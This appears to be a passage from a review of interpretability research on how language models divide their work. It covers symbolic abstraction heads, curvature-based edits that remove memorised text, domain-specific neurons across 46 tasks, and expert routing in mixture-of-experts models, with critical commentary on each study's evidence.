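A more general procedure would represent a word's role, whatever the word is. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for such a procedure using sequences of unrelated tokens. In one prompt, the model sees "iac ilege iac", then "ptest yi ptest", then "ks ixe", and should continue with "ks". The rule here is ABA, where the third item repeats the first; in the other rule, ABB, it repeats the second. Llama-3.1 70B was 95% accurate after two examples.

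Yang and colleagues describe three stages:

1. In early layers, symbol abstraction heads mark the last item of each example as an A or a B, depending on which earlier item it matches.
2. In middle layers, symbolic induction heads use the pattern in the examples to predict whether an A or a B comes next.
3. In late layers, retrieval heads find the token that has this role in the unfinished example and raise its logit.

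To isolate the early heads, the researchers paired each prompt with another that had the same right answer but followed the other rule. The partner of the prompt above is "ilege iac iac", "yi ptest ptest", "ixe ks", which also continues with "ks". They copied the activity at the third item of each example from the partner into the original prompt. If that activity represents a role, the model should now apply ABB to "ks ixe" and answer "ixe". According to their scores, certain early heads moved the model in this direction. Neither prompt has "ixe" as its right answer, so the effect can't come from simply copying a finished answer. That was a possible explanation for the arithmetic repairs that Naganna and colleagues reported.

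Yang and colleagues identified the symbolic induction heads with the same kind of copying at the end of the prompt. For the retrieval heads, they used two prompts with the same rule but the last two tokens in the opposite order. Each kind of head attended mostly where the account predicts. For any of the three kinds, switching off the highest-scoring heads quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to almost zero, while switching off the control sets did so only when they included almost all the heads in the model.

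The heads' output still contained traces of the particular tokens, so it isn't purely abstract. But a decoder trained to tell ABA from ABB with one set of tokens was over 98% accurate with entirely different tokens, so part of the output represents the rule independently of the content. Yang and colleagues suggest that content effects might arise because models only approximate symbolic processing, but they did not test this on syllogisms.

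They found all three kinds of head in the nine Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models they tested. The four GPT-2 models did poorly on the task and had no clear symbol abstraction heads, so GPT-2 Medium's circuit for syllogisms probably doesn't depend on this more general mechanism.

The three stages also appeared when models completed letter sequences by moving forwards or backwards in the alphabet, and when they completed analogies based on synonyms or antonyms. The heads that mattered for the ABA and ABB rules tended to matter for the letter sequences too, but their importance for those rules had a low or negative correlation with their importance for the word analogies. The models seem to use the same procedure across these tasks but carry it out with partly different heads.

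### Follow-up studies in 2026

Wessel, in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, traced the three stages in three model families and found that they already work long before a model is accurate. The effect of individual heads grew up to eightfold as the number of examples in the prompt rose from one to ten. When activity from prompts with more examples was copied into the model's processing of a prompt with one example, accuracy rose from 17% to 88%. With no examples, it rose from 1% to 56%. A model can therefore fail at a rule because its circuit is too weakly active, even though the necessary parts are present.

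*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (Li and Webb, 2026) reproduced only part of the account. Webb also co-wrote the original study. Li and Webb trained small transformers from scratch on ABA and ABB sequences, and the models developed symbol abstraction heads but not symbolic induction or retrieval heads. Instead, the models kept the two candidate tokens in separate sets of directions, then rotated these sets according to the rule so that the right token was in position for the output. Li and Webb suspect that the missing heads develop only when the training rules are more varied.

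Their main finding is that varied training data leads to symbolic mechanisms. They measured how often changing the internal representation of a role made a model give the answer that the opposite rule requires. With a vocabulary of 100 tokens, this happened in 5% of cases when there were two rules and in 95% when there were ten. Both sets of models had reached 95% accuracy, so accuracy alone was not enough to tell which of them used roles. Models with a small vocabulary often developed the mechanism if training continued long after they had learned the task.

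The difference also affected behaviour. In some training sets, each token appeared only as an A or only as a B. Small-vocabulary models trained on these sets did well until the researchers reversed the roles, and then failed, while models with larger vocabularies still followed the rule. A network without attention passed the same intervention test, so this kind of abstraction does not require a transformer.

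### Removing directions that few texts use

Circuit studies start with a task and look for the parts of the model that perform it. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) started with the weights instead. They removed parts of the weights that matter little on average across ordinary text, then measured which abilities declined.

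Training reduces a model's loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text. Curvature measures how sharply the loss rises when the weights move slightly in a given direction. A memorised passage usually depends on precise weights, so the loss on that passage has high curvature in some direction, but the direction differs for each passage. Suppose that moving the weights in one direction raises the loss by 10 on one text in a thousand and has no effect on the others. The average rise is 0.01. If moving them in another direction raises the loss by 1 on half of the texts, the average rise is 0.5. Average curvature therefore tends to be high for mechanisms that many texts share and low for memorised passages.

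Computing the curvature for every combination of weights is impractical, so Merullo and colleagues estimated it with a method called K-FAC, using about 20 million tokens. For each weight matrix W, they found the main patterns vⱼ in its inputs, with strengths μⱼ, and the main patterns uᵢ in the gradients at its output, with strengths λᵢ. They then rewrote the matrix as

W = Σ cᵢⱼ uᵢvⱼᵀ, where cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀWvⱼ.

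Each term is a component with an estimated curvature of λᵢμⱼ. This is high if the input pattern is strong across the data and the loss is sensitive to the output pattern. The researchers kept the highest-curvature components that together made up 60% of the total curvature and set the rest to zero. In the 7-billion-weight OLMo 2 model, they edited two of the three weight matrices in the MLP blocks of layers 23, 24 and 25.

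| Ability | Share of the original score that remained |
|---|---|
| Logic without numbers | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text provided | 93–99% |
| Questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

On the TriviaQA quiz, accuracy fell from 78.0% to 64.8% when the model answered from memory, but only from 76.0% to 72.0% when it also had the relevant Wikipedia article. Accuracy fell most on rare facts. It dropped by 78% relative to the original for naming a company's chief executive, but changed little for common facts such as a country's largest city.

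The losses in arithmetic are especially informative because written solutions show the reasoning separately from the calculation. In one problem, the edited model correctly worked out that three cities had 20, 80 and 160 sheep, using the same words as the original model, but gave the total as 220 instead of 260. After the edit, accuracy fell from 29.2% to 11.6% on multi-step arithmetic but rose from 76.4% to 81.2% on expressions such as "not True and False".

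General damage to the model doesn't explain this pattern well. Merullo and colleagues compared their curvature edit with BalancedSubnet, a method that learns which weights to switch off to remove memorised text. BalancedSubnet harmed the model's prediction of ordinary text slightly more, but the model kept 90% of its score on school mathematics problems, compared with 66% after the curvature edit. Arithmetic prompts also activated the low-curvature components more strongly, relative to the high-curvature ones, than ordinary text did.

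The evidence that the model can still reason logically after the edit is less complete than it looks in the table. In the test closest to syllogisms, the model judges whether an argument is valid. The original model scored only 54.0%, barely above guessing, so it had almost no ability to lose, and its score of 52.0% after the edit shows little. The results are more convincing for Boolean expressions and for puzzles about who is telling the truth, on which the model scored 82.4% before the edit and 82.8% after.

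The choice of layers may also matter. The edit changed only late MLP blocks, while the circuits for syllogisms and ABA rules consist of attention heads, many of them in earlier layers. Logical reasoning might survive the edit because most of it happens outside the edited blocks, regardless of the curvature of the weights it uses. Editing attention weights or earlier MLP blocks would test this explanation.

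Low curvature also does not prove memorisation. Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that arithmetic might depend on memorised sums or on precise structures that few texts use. In image generators, *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) found that a related measure, curvature with respect to the input, could help show when a model had begun to memorise its training data, but not how many copies of a particular image the data contained.

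Even with these reservations, "reasoning" should be treated as several abilities. A mathematics problem can require a model to follow an argument, recall a fact and calculate, and damage to the weights can affect these steps very differently. A model may score low on such problems because it calculates poorly, even if its logic is intact.

The low curvature of arithmetic is consistent with the reuse of addition features in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Average curvature measures how much a component matters across all text, so a component that affects only a tiny share of tokens can have low curvature and still be used in many domains.

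## Forty-six tasks in four domains

Removing low-curvature weights harmed arithmetic much more than logic, but a single edit can't show how a model's abilities divide up as a whole. In August 2026, Han and colleagues looked for the most important neurons for each of 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. People seem to handle each domain with a separate network in the brain. Han and colleagues found that tasks in the same domain shared many more of these neurons than tasks in different domains.

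### Four networks in the human brain

Neuroscientists locate a brain network by comparing activity under two conditions. They identify the language network by finding regions that respond more when people read sentences than when they read lists of made-up words. These regions respond little to arithmetic. People with damage only in these regions can often still calculate, reason and work out what others are thinking, as AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) explain in *The LLM Language Network*. The multiple demand network responds more strongly as a task gets harder, whether the task is spatial, verbal or mathematical. The theory of mind network is active when people consider what someone believes or wants, and the intuitive physics network is active when they predict how objects will behave.

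Han and colleagues put arithmetic, logic and computer code in one domain because all three engage the multiple demand network.

| Domain | Tasks | Example of two versions of a problem | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | "Some customers know these" / "this" | "men" / "man" |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 666 / 18 and 486 / 18 | 37 and 27 |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | A rubber duck or an iron chain falls into water | "floats" / "sinks" |
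| Social reasoning | 9 | Ali has won or lost a competition | "joyful" / "sad" |

The groups are partly hypotheses, since nobody has recorded people's brain activity during many of these tasks. Some neuroscientists also dispute the underlying account. In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle mention critics who think the account relies too heavily on brain scans, and others who doubt that the form of language can be separated from its use.

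### Overlap and ablation

The six models have 24 to 123 billion weights and come from the Mistral, Qwen, OLMo and Llama families. Each task contains between 204 and 2,664 pairs of problems like those in the table. The two problems in a pair differ only in a detail that changes the right answer. For each model, Han and colleagues used only the pairs in which it solved both problems, and they left out any task in which it solved fewer than 60% of the pairs (guessing would solve 25%).

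They used attribution patching to score every MLP neuron at the last position in the prompt, just before the answer. For each task, they kept the neurons that most strongly supported the right answer, up to 0.1% of the model's neurons. This gave 1,311 neurons per task in the smallest model and 2,523 in the largest.

They also ran an ablation test on every pair of different tasks. For example, they could take the neurons they had found with equations and ask the model to sort a list of numbers in ascending order. As the model processed the list, they would set those neurons to the values they take when the instruction is to sort in descending order. If the neurons matter for sorting, the model should make mistakes.

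On average, tasks from the same domain overlapped by 12.9% and tasks from different domains by 3.0%. Ablation lowered accuracy by 25.9 percentage points within a domain and by 2.5 points across domains.

| Domain | Overlap within the domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy lost on the domain's other tasks | Accuracy lost on other domains' tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
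| Formal reasoning | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

This is stronger evidence of reuse than the specificity gaps that Li and Subramani measured. They tested how much performance on a task drops when the model loses that task's own circuit, whereas here removing neurons identified on one task damages performance on another. All six models had the same pattern, with overlaps of 11.1% to 14.2% within domains and 2.3% to 3.5% across them.

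The overall averages mostly reflect formal reasoning, which has 20 of the 46 tasks and therefore 190 of the 290 pairs of tasks that share a domain. Eight of those 20 tasks are close variants that differ only in the operations, the number of terms and whether the problem is in digits or words. If each domain counted equally, the average loss within a domain would be 19.1 points instead of 25.9.

The causal evidence is weakest for social reasoning. Changing social neurons affected other social tasks more than tasks in other domains, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). Social tasks also lost 3.7 points when the researchers changed neurons from other domains, about half as much as when they changed social neurons.

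The size of the losses also depends on the ablation method. Setting a neuron to its value for the alternative problem pushes the model towards a specific wrong answer. In Qwen2.5-32B, this reduced performance by between 5.6 and 32.9 points within a domain. Setting the same neurons to zero or to their average value reduced it by only 1.5 to 8.5 points, although the losses were still larger within domains than across them. The model can apparently keep most of its performance on each task without its top 0.1% of neurons.

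To see how ablation affects free writing, Han and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-32B how a rubber band left in a hot car would differ from one kept at room temperature. They zeroed a larger group of neurons, the top 5%. Without its language neurons, the model still said correctly that the heated band would pull back more weakly, but it made mistakes in grammar and word forms. Without its physical neurons, it wrote grammatical sentences but concluded that the heated band would return more closely to its original length. The contrast is clear but comes from one question.

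### Arithmetic, logic and code in one group

Han and colleagues also clustered the tasks into four groups by neuron overlap, without using the domain labels. The groups matched the four domains well, scoring 0.78 on the adjusted Rand index, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is a perfect match. The researchers chose the number of groups in advance, so the result does not show that four groups describe the models better than three or six.

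The formal group is the most informative part of this result because arithmetic, logic and code overlap even though they look quite different on the page. Social and physical problems differ so obviously that almost any method might separate them. If each school subject were a domain, the overlap within the formal group would count as sharing between domains. The same data can therefore support either separation or sharing, depending on where the researchers draw the boundaries.

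Some of the sharing may involve numbers more than reasoning. One code task is to predict what a short program prints after it multiplies a number by 4 and adds 3, which requires arithmetic. Sorting and several other code tasks also have numbers as answers. A neuron that favours one number over another could matter in all of them without carrying out a common reasoning step. However, other tasks in the group require only a word from a list or a judgement about an argument.

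### An overlap of 3.0% compared with chance

These overlaps are Jaccard figures with no correction for chance. Two random sets of 0.1% of the neurons would overlap by 0.05%, or by 0.1% if the same half of the neurons had positive scores in both tasks. An overlap of 3.0% is therefore 30 to 60 times the overlap expected by chance.

In a model with two million neurons, each task has 2,000 top neurons. Two tasks from different domains share about 117 of them, while random sets would share two to four. Two tasks from the same domain share about 460, less than a quarter. The domains therefore partly overlap, and tasks within a domain still differ. The neurons shared across domains could perform some general step, or they could just strongly influence the output in many settings.

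The division also becomes less sharp as the sets grow.

| Share of neurons kept | Overlap within domains | Overlap across domains | Overlap expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 0.025% |
| 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 2.6% |

The top 5% of neurons overlap only 1.4 times as much between tasks from the same domain as between tasks from different domains. Han and colleagues note that larger sets must overlap more, but chance accounts for only about a quarter of the 10.2% overlap. In Qwen2.5-32B, changing the top 5% of neurons for a task in another domain lowered performance by about 17 points, compared with 43 for a task in the same domain. The most influential neurons are the most specialised, and many of those with smaller effects contribute to several domains.

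### Shared vocabulary and a weaker model

Problems in the same domain use similar words, so neurons that respond to vocabulary could produce the same four groups. Han and colleagues repeated the clustering with four measures of prompt similarity. Word counts scored 0.12, averaged word vectors 0.36, a neural network trained to judge sentence similarity 0.39, and Qwen2.5-32B's initial token vectors 0.04. All are far below the 0.78 for neuron overlap.

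They also tested whether being in the same domain predicted overlap after accounting for how similar the prompts were. It did with all four measures of similarity, but the coefficient was only 0.14 with the sentence network, compared with 0.38 to 0.47 with the others. The meaning and style of the prompts may therefore explain a good part of the pattern. Layout could contribute too, since seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template, with two solved examples and a one-word answer, and three social tasks have a similar design.

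The comparisons cover the prompts but not the answers. One social task has answers such as "joyful" or "sad", and another has answers such as "joy" or "sadness". A neuron that favours happy words over sad ones could be important in both, even if the model recognises the emotions in different ways in each task.

As another control, the researchers ran the analysis on the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million weights. It solved both versions of 77% of the language pairs but only 3% to 9% of the pairs in the other domains. The scores in those domains are below the 25% expected from guessing because GPT-2 usually picked the same answer for both versions. Its neurons separated language from the three kinds of reasoning but did not clearly separate those three from one another. Han and colleagues conclude that the full division appears only in models that can solve the problems.

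GPT-2 is a limited control. Its output barely changes between two versions of a prompt, which leaves little for attribution patching to measure, and it is about 200 times smaller than the smallest of the main models. The GPT-2 result shows that the prompts don't produce four groups in every model, but not whether a large model would need to reason about the problems to produce those groups or only understand the words better than GPT-2 does. A large model that understood the text but failed the tasks would be a better comparison.

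### Parts outside the comparison

Attribution patching misses neurons that are equally active in both versions of a problem, such as those that recognise both 86 + 15 and 86 + 16 as addition. If one set of neurons helped the model follow instructions in all 46 tasks, the map might not show it.

Attention heads are also absent, though they perform much of the computation in the more general mechanisms from earlier sections, such as detecting a repeated word, moving information to the end of the prompt and applying an ABA pattern to new words. A model could use the same heads to collect the relevant facts about a falling glass and an angry colleague, then use different neurons to predict each outcome.

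Scoring only the last position may also explain why Han and colleagues found that only the language neurons had a substantial presence in early layers. They suggest that the model parses the text there before passing it to later reasoning systems. But in three of the eight language tasks, the detail that changes is the last word before the answer, as in "these" and "this", so early neurons at that position can respond to the change immediately. In most of the reasoning tasks, the change comes earlier in the prompt, and attention heads must carry it to the last position before any neuron there can respond. Early neurons at other positions might matter just as much for reasoning.

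Within these limits, the results are good evidence that models use different neurons to determine different kinds of answers, but much weaker evidence that all the computation leading up to those answers is separate.

### Grammar and reasoning circuits in smaller models

The language domain covers only grammar, word formation and word meaning. In *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023), Mahowald and colleagues call this formal linguistic competence and link it to the brain's language network. They call doing things with language, such as reasoning, recalling facts or following a story, functional competence. By their definition, what Han and colleagues call formal reasoning is part of functional competence.

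Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle looked for this division in five models with 2 to 8 billion weights. For five tasks about linguistic form and five functional tasks, they traced circuits, sets of connections between components large enough to recover at least 85% of the model's performance. The median overlap between circuits was 0.15 for two tasks about linguistic form, 0.11 for two functional tasks, and 0.11 for one of each. They found no clear language region, because the language circuits overlapped only slightly more with one another than with the rest.

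The division was clearer when they tested one task's circuit on another task. A score of 0 means the circuit performed only as well as the model does on an altered input, and a score of 1 means it matched the full model. The median score was 0.11 between two tasks about form and 0.14 between two functional tasks, but only 0.01 to 0.05 between tasks of different types. Scores were low even within a type, but clustering the tasks by these scores separated all the tasks about form from all the functional ones.

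Several differences could explain why Han and colleagues found a sharper division. One is unit size, since every circuit in the smaller models contained all the MLP blocks. But Hanna and colleagues found low overlap everywhere when they compared individual entries in the components' outputs. Another difference is that Hanna and colleagues' circuits had to reproduce most of the model's performance, so they included many weaker parts, and the domains also blur among the weaker parts of the larger models. A third is that Han and colleagues' language tasks are more alike, since three of the eight test whether a noun agrees with a word such as "this" or "these".

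### Parsing a sentence and an arithmetic expression

Arithmetic and grammar both involve grouping elements, so a model might reuse the same circuit for both. In 6 + 2 × 5, the 2 and 5 belong together, much as "many" and "students" do in "many students study". Studies of people give mixed evidence for this kind of sharing. Some patients who have lost most of their grammar can still do arithmetic with nested expressions, but one experiment found that the structure of an arithmetic expression can influence how people process a sentence.

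*Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, 2026) looked for a shared circuit in five models with about 2 to 8 billion weights. One task was to identify which part of an expression to calculate first, and another was to identify the head of the smallest phrase in a short sentence. The models were also tested on ordinary sums and grammar tasks. The circuits consisted of the most important 2.5% of connections between components. The table gives some of the results for Qwen3-8B, on the same scale as before.

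| Source of the circuit | Sums in digits | Sums in words | First operation | Head of a phrase | Subject-verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums in digits | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.04 | −0.01 |
| Sums in words | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.05 | −0.01 |
| First operation | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.57 | 0.14 | −0.06 |
| Head of a phrase | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.69 | −0.03 |
| Subject-verb agreement | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.03 | 1.13 |

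The two parsing circuits scored only 0.14 and 0.18 on each other's tasks, and the circuit for sums was useless for subject-verb agreement. But the circuits for sums in digits and in English words were nearly interchangeable. De Varda and colleagues found only a small overlap between the neurons for these two formats, so this is another case where different neurons may belong to circuits that do similar work.

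The separation is less complete in the other direction. The agreement circuit scored 0.24 on sums, 40% of the sums circuit's score. Kisako and colleagues suggest that a small number of influential connections support many tasks. The agreement circuit also did better than the sentence-parsing circuit at finding the first operation, but this is probably misleading, because the researchers scored only the first token of the answer. When they scored complete answers, most grammar circuits did worse on that task.

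The researchers also asked the model to convert an expression from words to digits without calculating the result. With circuits of the same size, the conversion circuit scored 0.54 on sums, almost as high as the circuit for sums. The researchers think the conversion circuit contained connections it didn't need. When they used, for each task, the smallest circuit that recovered 85% of the performance, conversion circuits did worse on other tasks and arithmetic remained separate from grammar.

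The parsing result does not rule out a shared mechanism for structure. A model may process "many students study" without using the components it needs to name the head of a phrase, just as many people speak grammatically but couldn't name the head of a phrase. The same may be true of arithmetic. The circuit for sums scored only 0.36 on finding the first operation, which suggests that the model doesn't calculate by first dividing an expression into parts as a person would.

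### Units that respond more to language

AlKhamissi and colleagues applied the neuroscientists' method to language models. They presented 240 sentences and 240 lists of made-up words, and looked for the units whose activity differed most between the two. A unit here is one entry in a layer's output vector, not an MLP neuron. They then set the top 1% of these units to zero in ten models. After this change, Mistral-7B continued "The quick brown fox" with "fool" over and over, but it still wrote "jumps over the lazy dog" when the same number of random units were set to zero instead.

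The method gave mixed results when applied to reasoning. To find units for the multiple demand network, the researchers compared hard and easy arithmetic. For theory of mind, they compared ten stories about people with false beliefs and ten about outdated photographs or signs. Removing these units had the expected effect in only three of ten models for reasoning and four of ten for theory of mind.

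AlKhamissi and colleagues also report that a model without its language units can't do any task posed in words, yet removing Han and colleagues' language neurons hardly affected reasoning. The two methods test for different things. AlKhamissi and colleagues compare sentences with lists of made-up words, which differ in almost everything a reader needs, including grammar and meaning. Han and colleagues compare, for example, "these" with "this", which differ only in number, so they find the neurons that choose between "men" and "man". A model can lose the ability to make that choice and still understand a question about rubber bands.

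The severe damage may also have another cause. Some units in language models have activity up to 20 times higher than others in the same layer, and even small errors in their values can ruin the output. Hanna and colleagues point out that a search for large differences in activity tends to find these units. Setting them to zero could break a model without revealing anything about language in particular.

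A later study from the same group, *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025), raises further doubts about using the method to study reasoning. It tested 11 language models and five models that also accept images. Removing the units that responded most to a task did not reliably harm performance more than removing random units. On all three theory of mind tests, removing the mathematics units did more damage than removing the theory of mind units. This could mean that the tasks share units, or equally that the method finds units important for almost everything. The mixed results are therefore weak evidence against separate domains of reasoning.

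The social domain also depends on what counts as language. People often have to consider a speaker's beliefs and intentions to understand a hint or a sarcastic remark, a skill called pragmatic reasoning. None of the eight language tasks on the map requires it. In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) tested 48 models and found that those that did better on theory of mind also tended to do better on pragmatics (r = 0.68). When the researchers controlled for model size and fine-tuning, theory of mind scores predicted pragmatics scores better than two general language benchmarks did. Better models may simply improve at both, so this is only indirect evidence of a shared mechanism. The researchers also collected a much larger set of stories for locating theory of mind units, and describe the combined evidence from behaviour and ablation as suggestive. If this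 evidence holds up, some uses of language belong in the social domain.

### Interference as an explanation

According to one theory, the human brain has specialised networks because they save energy. The brain uses about 20% of the body's energy, and activating only a few neurons for each task reduces that use. Language models are under no such pressure, because training does not penalise active neurons. Han and colleagues therefore argue that specialisation can arise without a need to save energy, and propose that it protects a model from interference.

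To predict the next word near the end of a detective novel, a model may have to eliminate suspects by deduction, infer their motives and judge whether a bullet could have come through the window, all while following the grammar. If these processes used the same neurons at the same time, their signals could mix. During training, an update that improves physical reasoning might also damage grammar if both depend on the same neurons. Separate neurons would reduce both problems.

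The explanation is plausible, but Han and colleagues did not test it. The idea of interference in training fits Li, Sen and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning on one task can lower a model's score on another task that uses many of the same parts. But models routinely mix unrelated concepts in the same neurons (superposition), so they can tolerate some interference. Neurons might also specialise simply because problems in one domain have similar inputs and answers, so a neuron that helps with one problem is likely to help with others.

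Researchers could distinguish these explanations by training two models on the same problems, combining several domains in each text for one model and keeping them in separate texts for the other. If the need to process several kinds of information at once causes the separation, the first model should develop more distinct sets of neurons.

Han and colleagues also see the resemblance to the brain as a sign that modularity may be a general principle of intelligent systems, much as wings evolved separately in birds and bats. The resemblance is limited, however, because the specialised neurons for all four domains lie mostly in the same middle and late layers, whereas brain networks occupy different regions. *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities* likewise describes distinct clusters of skills without the highly localised specialisation of some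 biological systems. The models also did not develop independently of people. They learned from human writing and may have picked up some of their divisions between kinds of problem from it.

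## Experts in mixture-of-experts models

Han and colleagues had to search for groups of specialised neurons because the models they studied have no built-in divisions inside an MLP block. In a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, each MLP block consists of several separate networks, called experts, and the model uses only a few of them for each token. If the model used some experts for medicine and others for law, researchers could see this by recording which experts were active. In this section, "domain" usually means the subject of a text, but language and task format also affect the results.

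### How a router chooses experts

Each MoE layer has a router, a small matrix of weights W that gives every expert a score for the current token. In Mixtral 8x7B, an open model that Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024) describe in *Mixtral of Experts*, each layer has eight experts and the router picks the two with the highest scores. If x is the vector that enters the layer and Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, the layer computes

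y = Σ gᵢEᵢ(x), where g = softmax(Top2(xW)).

Top2 keeps the two highest scores, and the softmax function turns them into positive weights that add up to 1. Suppose a layer has four experts with scores of 2, 1, 0.5 and −1. The router keeps the first two experts and gives them weights of e²/(e² + e¹) = 0.73 and e¹/(e² + e¹) = 0.27. The output is 0.73E₁(x) + 0.27E₂(x), and the model does not run the other two experts.

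The router selects experts separately for each token at each layer. Mixtral has 47 billion weights but uses only 13 billion of them for any one token, so it can store more information than an ordinary model that uses the same amount of computation per token. Every token passes through all the attention heads, which are not divided into experts.

Load balancing during training works against experts dividing the work by subject. A router otherwise tends to send most tokens to a few experts, and the others hardly learn, so developers add a term to the training loss that penalises uneven use. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) describes why a division by subject seemed natural. If one expert contained what a model needs for medical text, the model could skip the other experts on a medical token and lose nothing.

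### No clear subjects in Mixtral

When they released Mixtral, Jiang and colleagues checked whether its experts specialized by subject. They counted how often each expert handled tokens from different kinds of text. In the first, middle and last layers, each expert's share of the tokens was very similar for scientific papers, biology abstracts and philosophy papers. The shares differed slightly only for a set of computer-generated mathematics problems, probably because the language in them is so artificial.

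Routing followed the surface of the text more closely than its subject. The indentation in code always went to the same experts, especially in the first and last layers. Neighbouring tokens also tended to share an expert. In the middle layer, two consecutive tokens had the same first-choice expert 24% to 28% of the time, compared with 12.5% by chance. Lasy and colleagues later repeated the subject comparison on gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, and again found little difference between kinds of text.

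### The same experts for nine groups of subjects

In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) reported even less specialization among experts. They tested OLMoE-1B-7B, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B, which have 64 or 128 experts per layer and use six or eight for each token. They took questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test, and combined its 57 subjects into nine groups, such as mathematics, humanities, and business and law. For each group, they averaged the weight that the router gave each expert at the last token of the prompt and listed the top six or eight experts.

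The lists for different groups had an average Jaccard index of 0.87 in all three models. Two lists of eight that share seven experts would score 0.78, and random lists would score 0.03 to 0.07. The lowest score in any layer was 0.53, in Qwen3.

Wang and colleagues also identified a group of experts in each layer that they call a standing committee. An expert belongs to it if it is on the lists for more than 80% of the groups and no other such expert ranks both higher on average and more steadily. The committees have one to five members. Their share of the routing weight ranges from 14% to 71% and exceeds half in only 15 of the 90 layers, which doesn't support the researchers' statement that these experts consistently receive the majority. The shares are still large, since an even division would give each expert less than 2%.

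### Multiple-choice questions and web text

The format of the test could produce much of this overlap. Multiple-choice prompts usually end the same way whatever the subject, for example with "Answer:", and the model must then name a letter, in law as in chemistry. The Mixtral results suggest that routing depends strongly on the current token, so the router's inputs for different subjects are probably most similar at the last token.

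Wang and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V2-Lite on 1,000 ordinary web pages in ten languages. They again found committees of one to four experts, which received 12% to 66% of the routing weight, so concentrated routing is not limited to multiple-choice questions. But they grouped the pages by language, so the check doesn't show that web pages on different subjects use the same experts.

The members of the committees also changed. In the 14 layers for which Wang and colleagues report both results, the committees have 32 members in total on MMLU and 28 on web text, and only eight are the same. Random committees of these sizes would share about one. A few experts seem important in both settings, but most committee members change with the kind of text, the language or the task.

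In another experiment, Wang and colleagues stopped DeepSeek-V2-Lite from using the committee in one layer at a time. Its accuracy on MMLU fell from 39% to 12% when they did this in an early layer and to 3% when they did it in the last one, and the share of questions without an answer rose from 3% to more than a third. Guessing would give 25%, so the model seems to have lost the ability to answer in the normal way, and the result is weak evidence about its knowledge of any subject. The researchers acknowledge that they did not compare this with switching off other experts.

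They also found that committee experts often handle words such as "the", "in", "which" and "suppose", while technical terms are spread over many experts. They take this as a sign that the committee controls reasoning and grammar. The pattern fits the claim about grammar well, but an expert that receives the word "suppose" doesn't necessarily do any of the reasoning that follows it.

### Many small topics in one expert

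Lasy and colleagues instead describe each expert as specialising in many unrelated topics at once. They used sparse autoencoders to find the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose a given expert, then sorted the features by meaning into about 50 clusters. In the deepest layer tested in each model, an expert's 20 features fell into an average of 11.3 different clusters in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE. Features assigned at random would fall into about 16.6.

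The paper compares these figures with a prediction that an expert in a single subject would have features in only one cluster. That prediction is too strict, because a medical expert could have features for anatomy, diseases and surgery in three different clusters. Still, 11 clusters out of 50 is a lot for one subject, and the experts are only somewhat more coherent than chance.

Lasy and colleagues suggest two reasons for this mixture. First, two unrelated topics rarely occur together, so an expert can handle both with little risk that their signals interfere. Second, load balancing could have the same effect. If a small training batch contains only a few documents, one of them about medicine, the router has to spread the medical tokens over many experts to use all the experts evenly within the batch.

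Mixed experts can still matter more for some subjects than for others. *What Gets Activated* (2026) reports an experiment that raised or lowered the routing weights of experts associated with a domain. In mathematics, Mixtral scored 82.1% with the weights raised and 78.1% with them lowered, and a DeepSeek model scored 86.8% and 81.3%. The differences are modest, but a model with no division by subject should not show them.

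### Specialised neurons inside mixed experts

Two subjects can use the same expert without using the same neurons in it, as with a whole MLP block. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues tested this on six models, including OLMoE and four generations of Qwen, in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (November 2026). They used nine groups of text: open-ended text and multiple-choice questions for each of chat, mathematics, medicine and Chinese, plus open-ended text about code.

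They gave each neuron a score for how much it adds to the layer's output on a group of texts:

score = ‖w‖ × √(Σ [p(t)a(t)]²)

Here a(t) is the neuron's activation on token t, p(t) is the routing weight of its expert, and ‖w‖ is the length of the vector that the neuron adds to the output per unit of activation. The sum runs over all tokens, and p(t) is zero when the router does not send token t to that expert. For example, a neuron with activations of 3 and 4 on two tokens, a routing weight of 0.5 on both and an output length of 2 scores 2 × √(1.5² + 2²) = 5.

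Unlike attribution patching, this score does not depend on a contrast between two inputs, so it includes neurons that are active throughout a text. It also covers every token, not just the last. However, a large contribution may not affect the answer.

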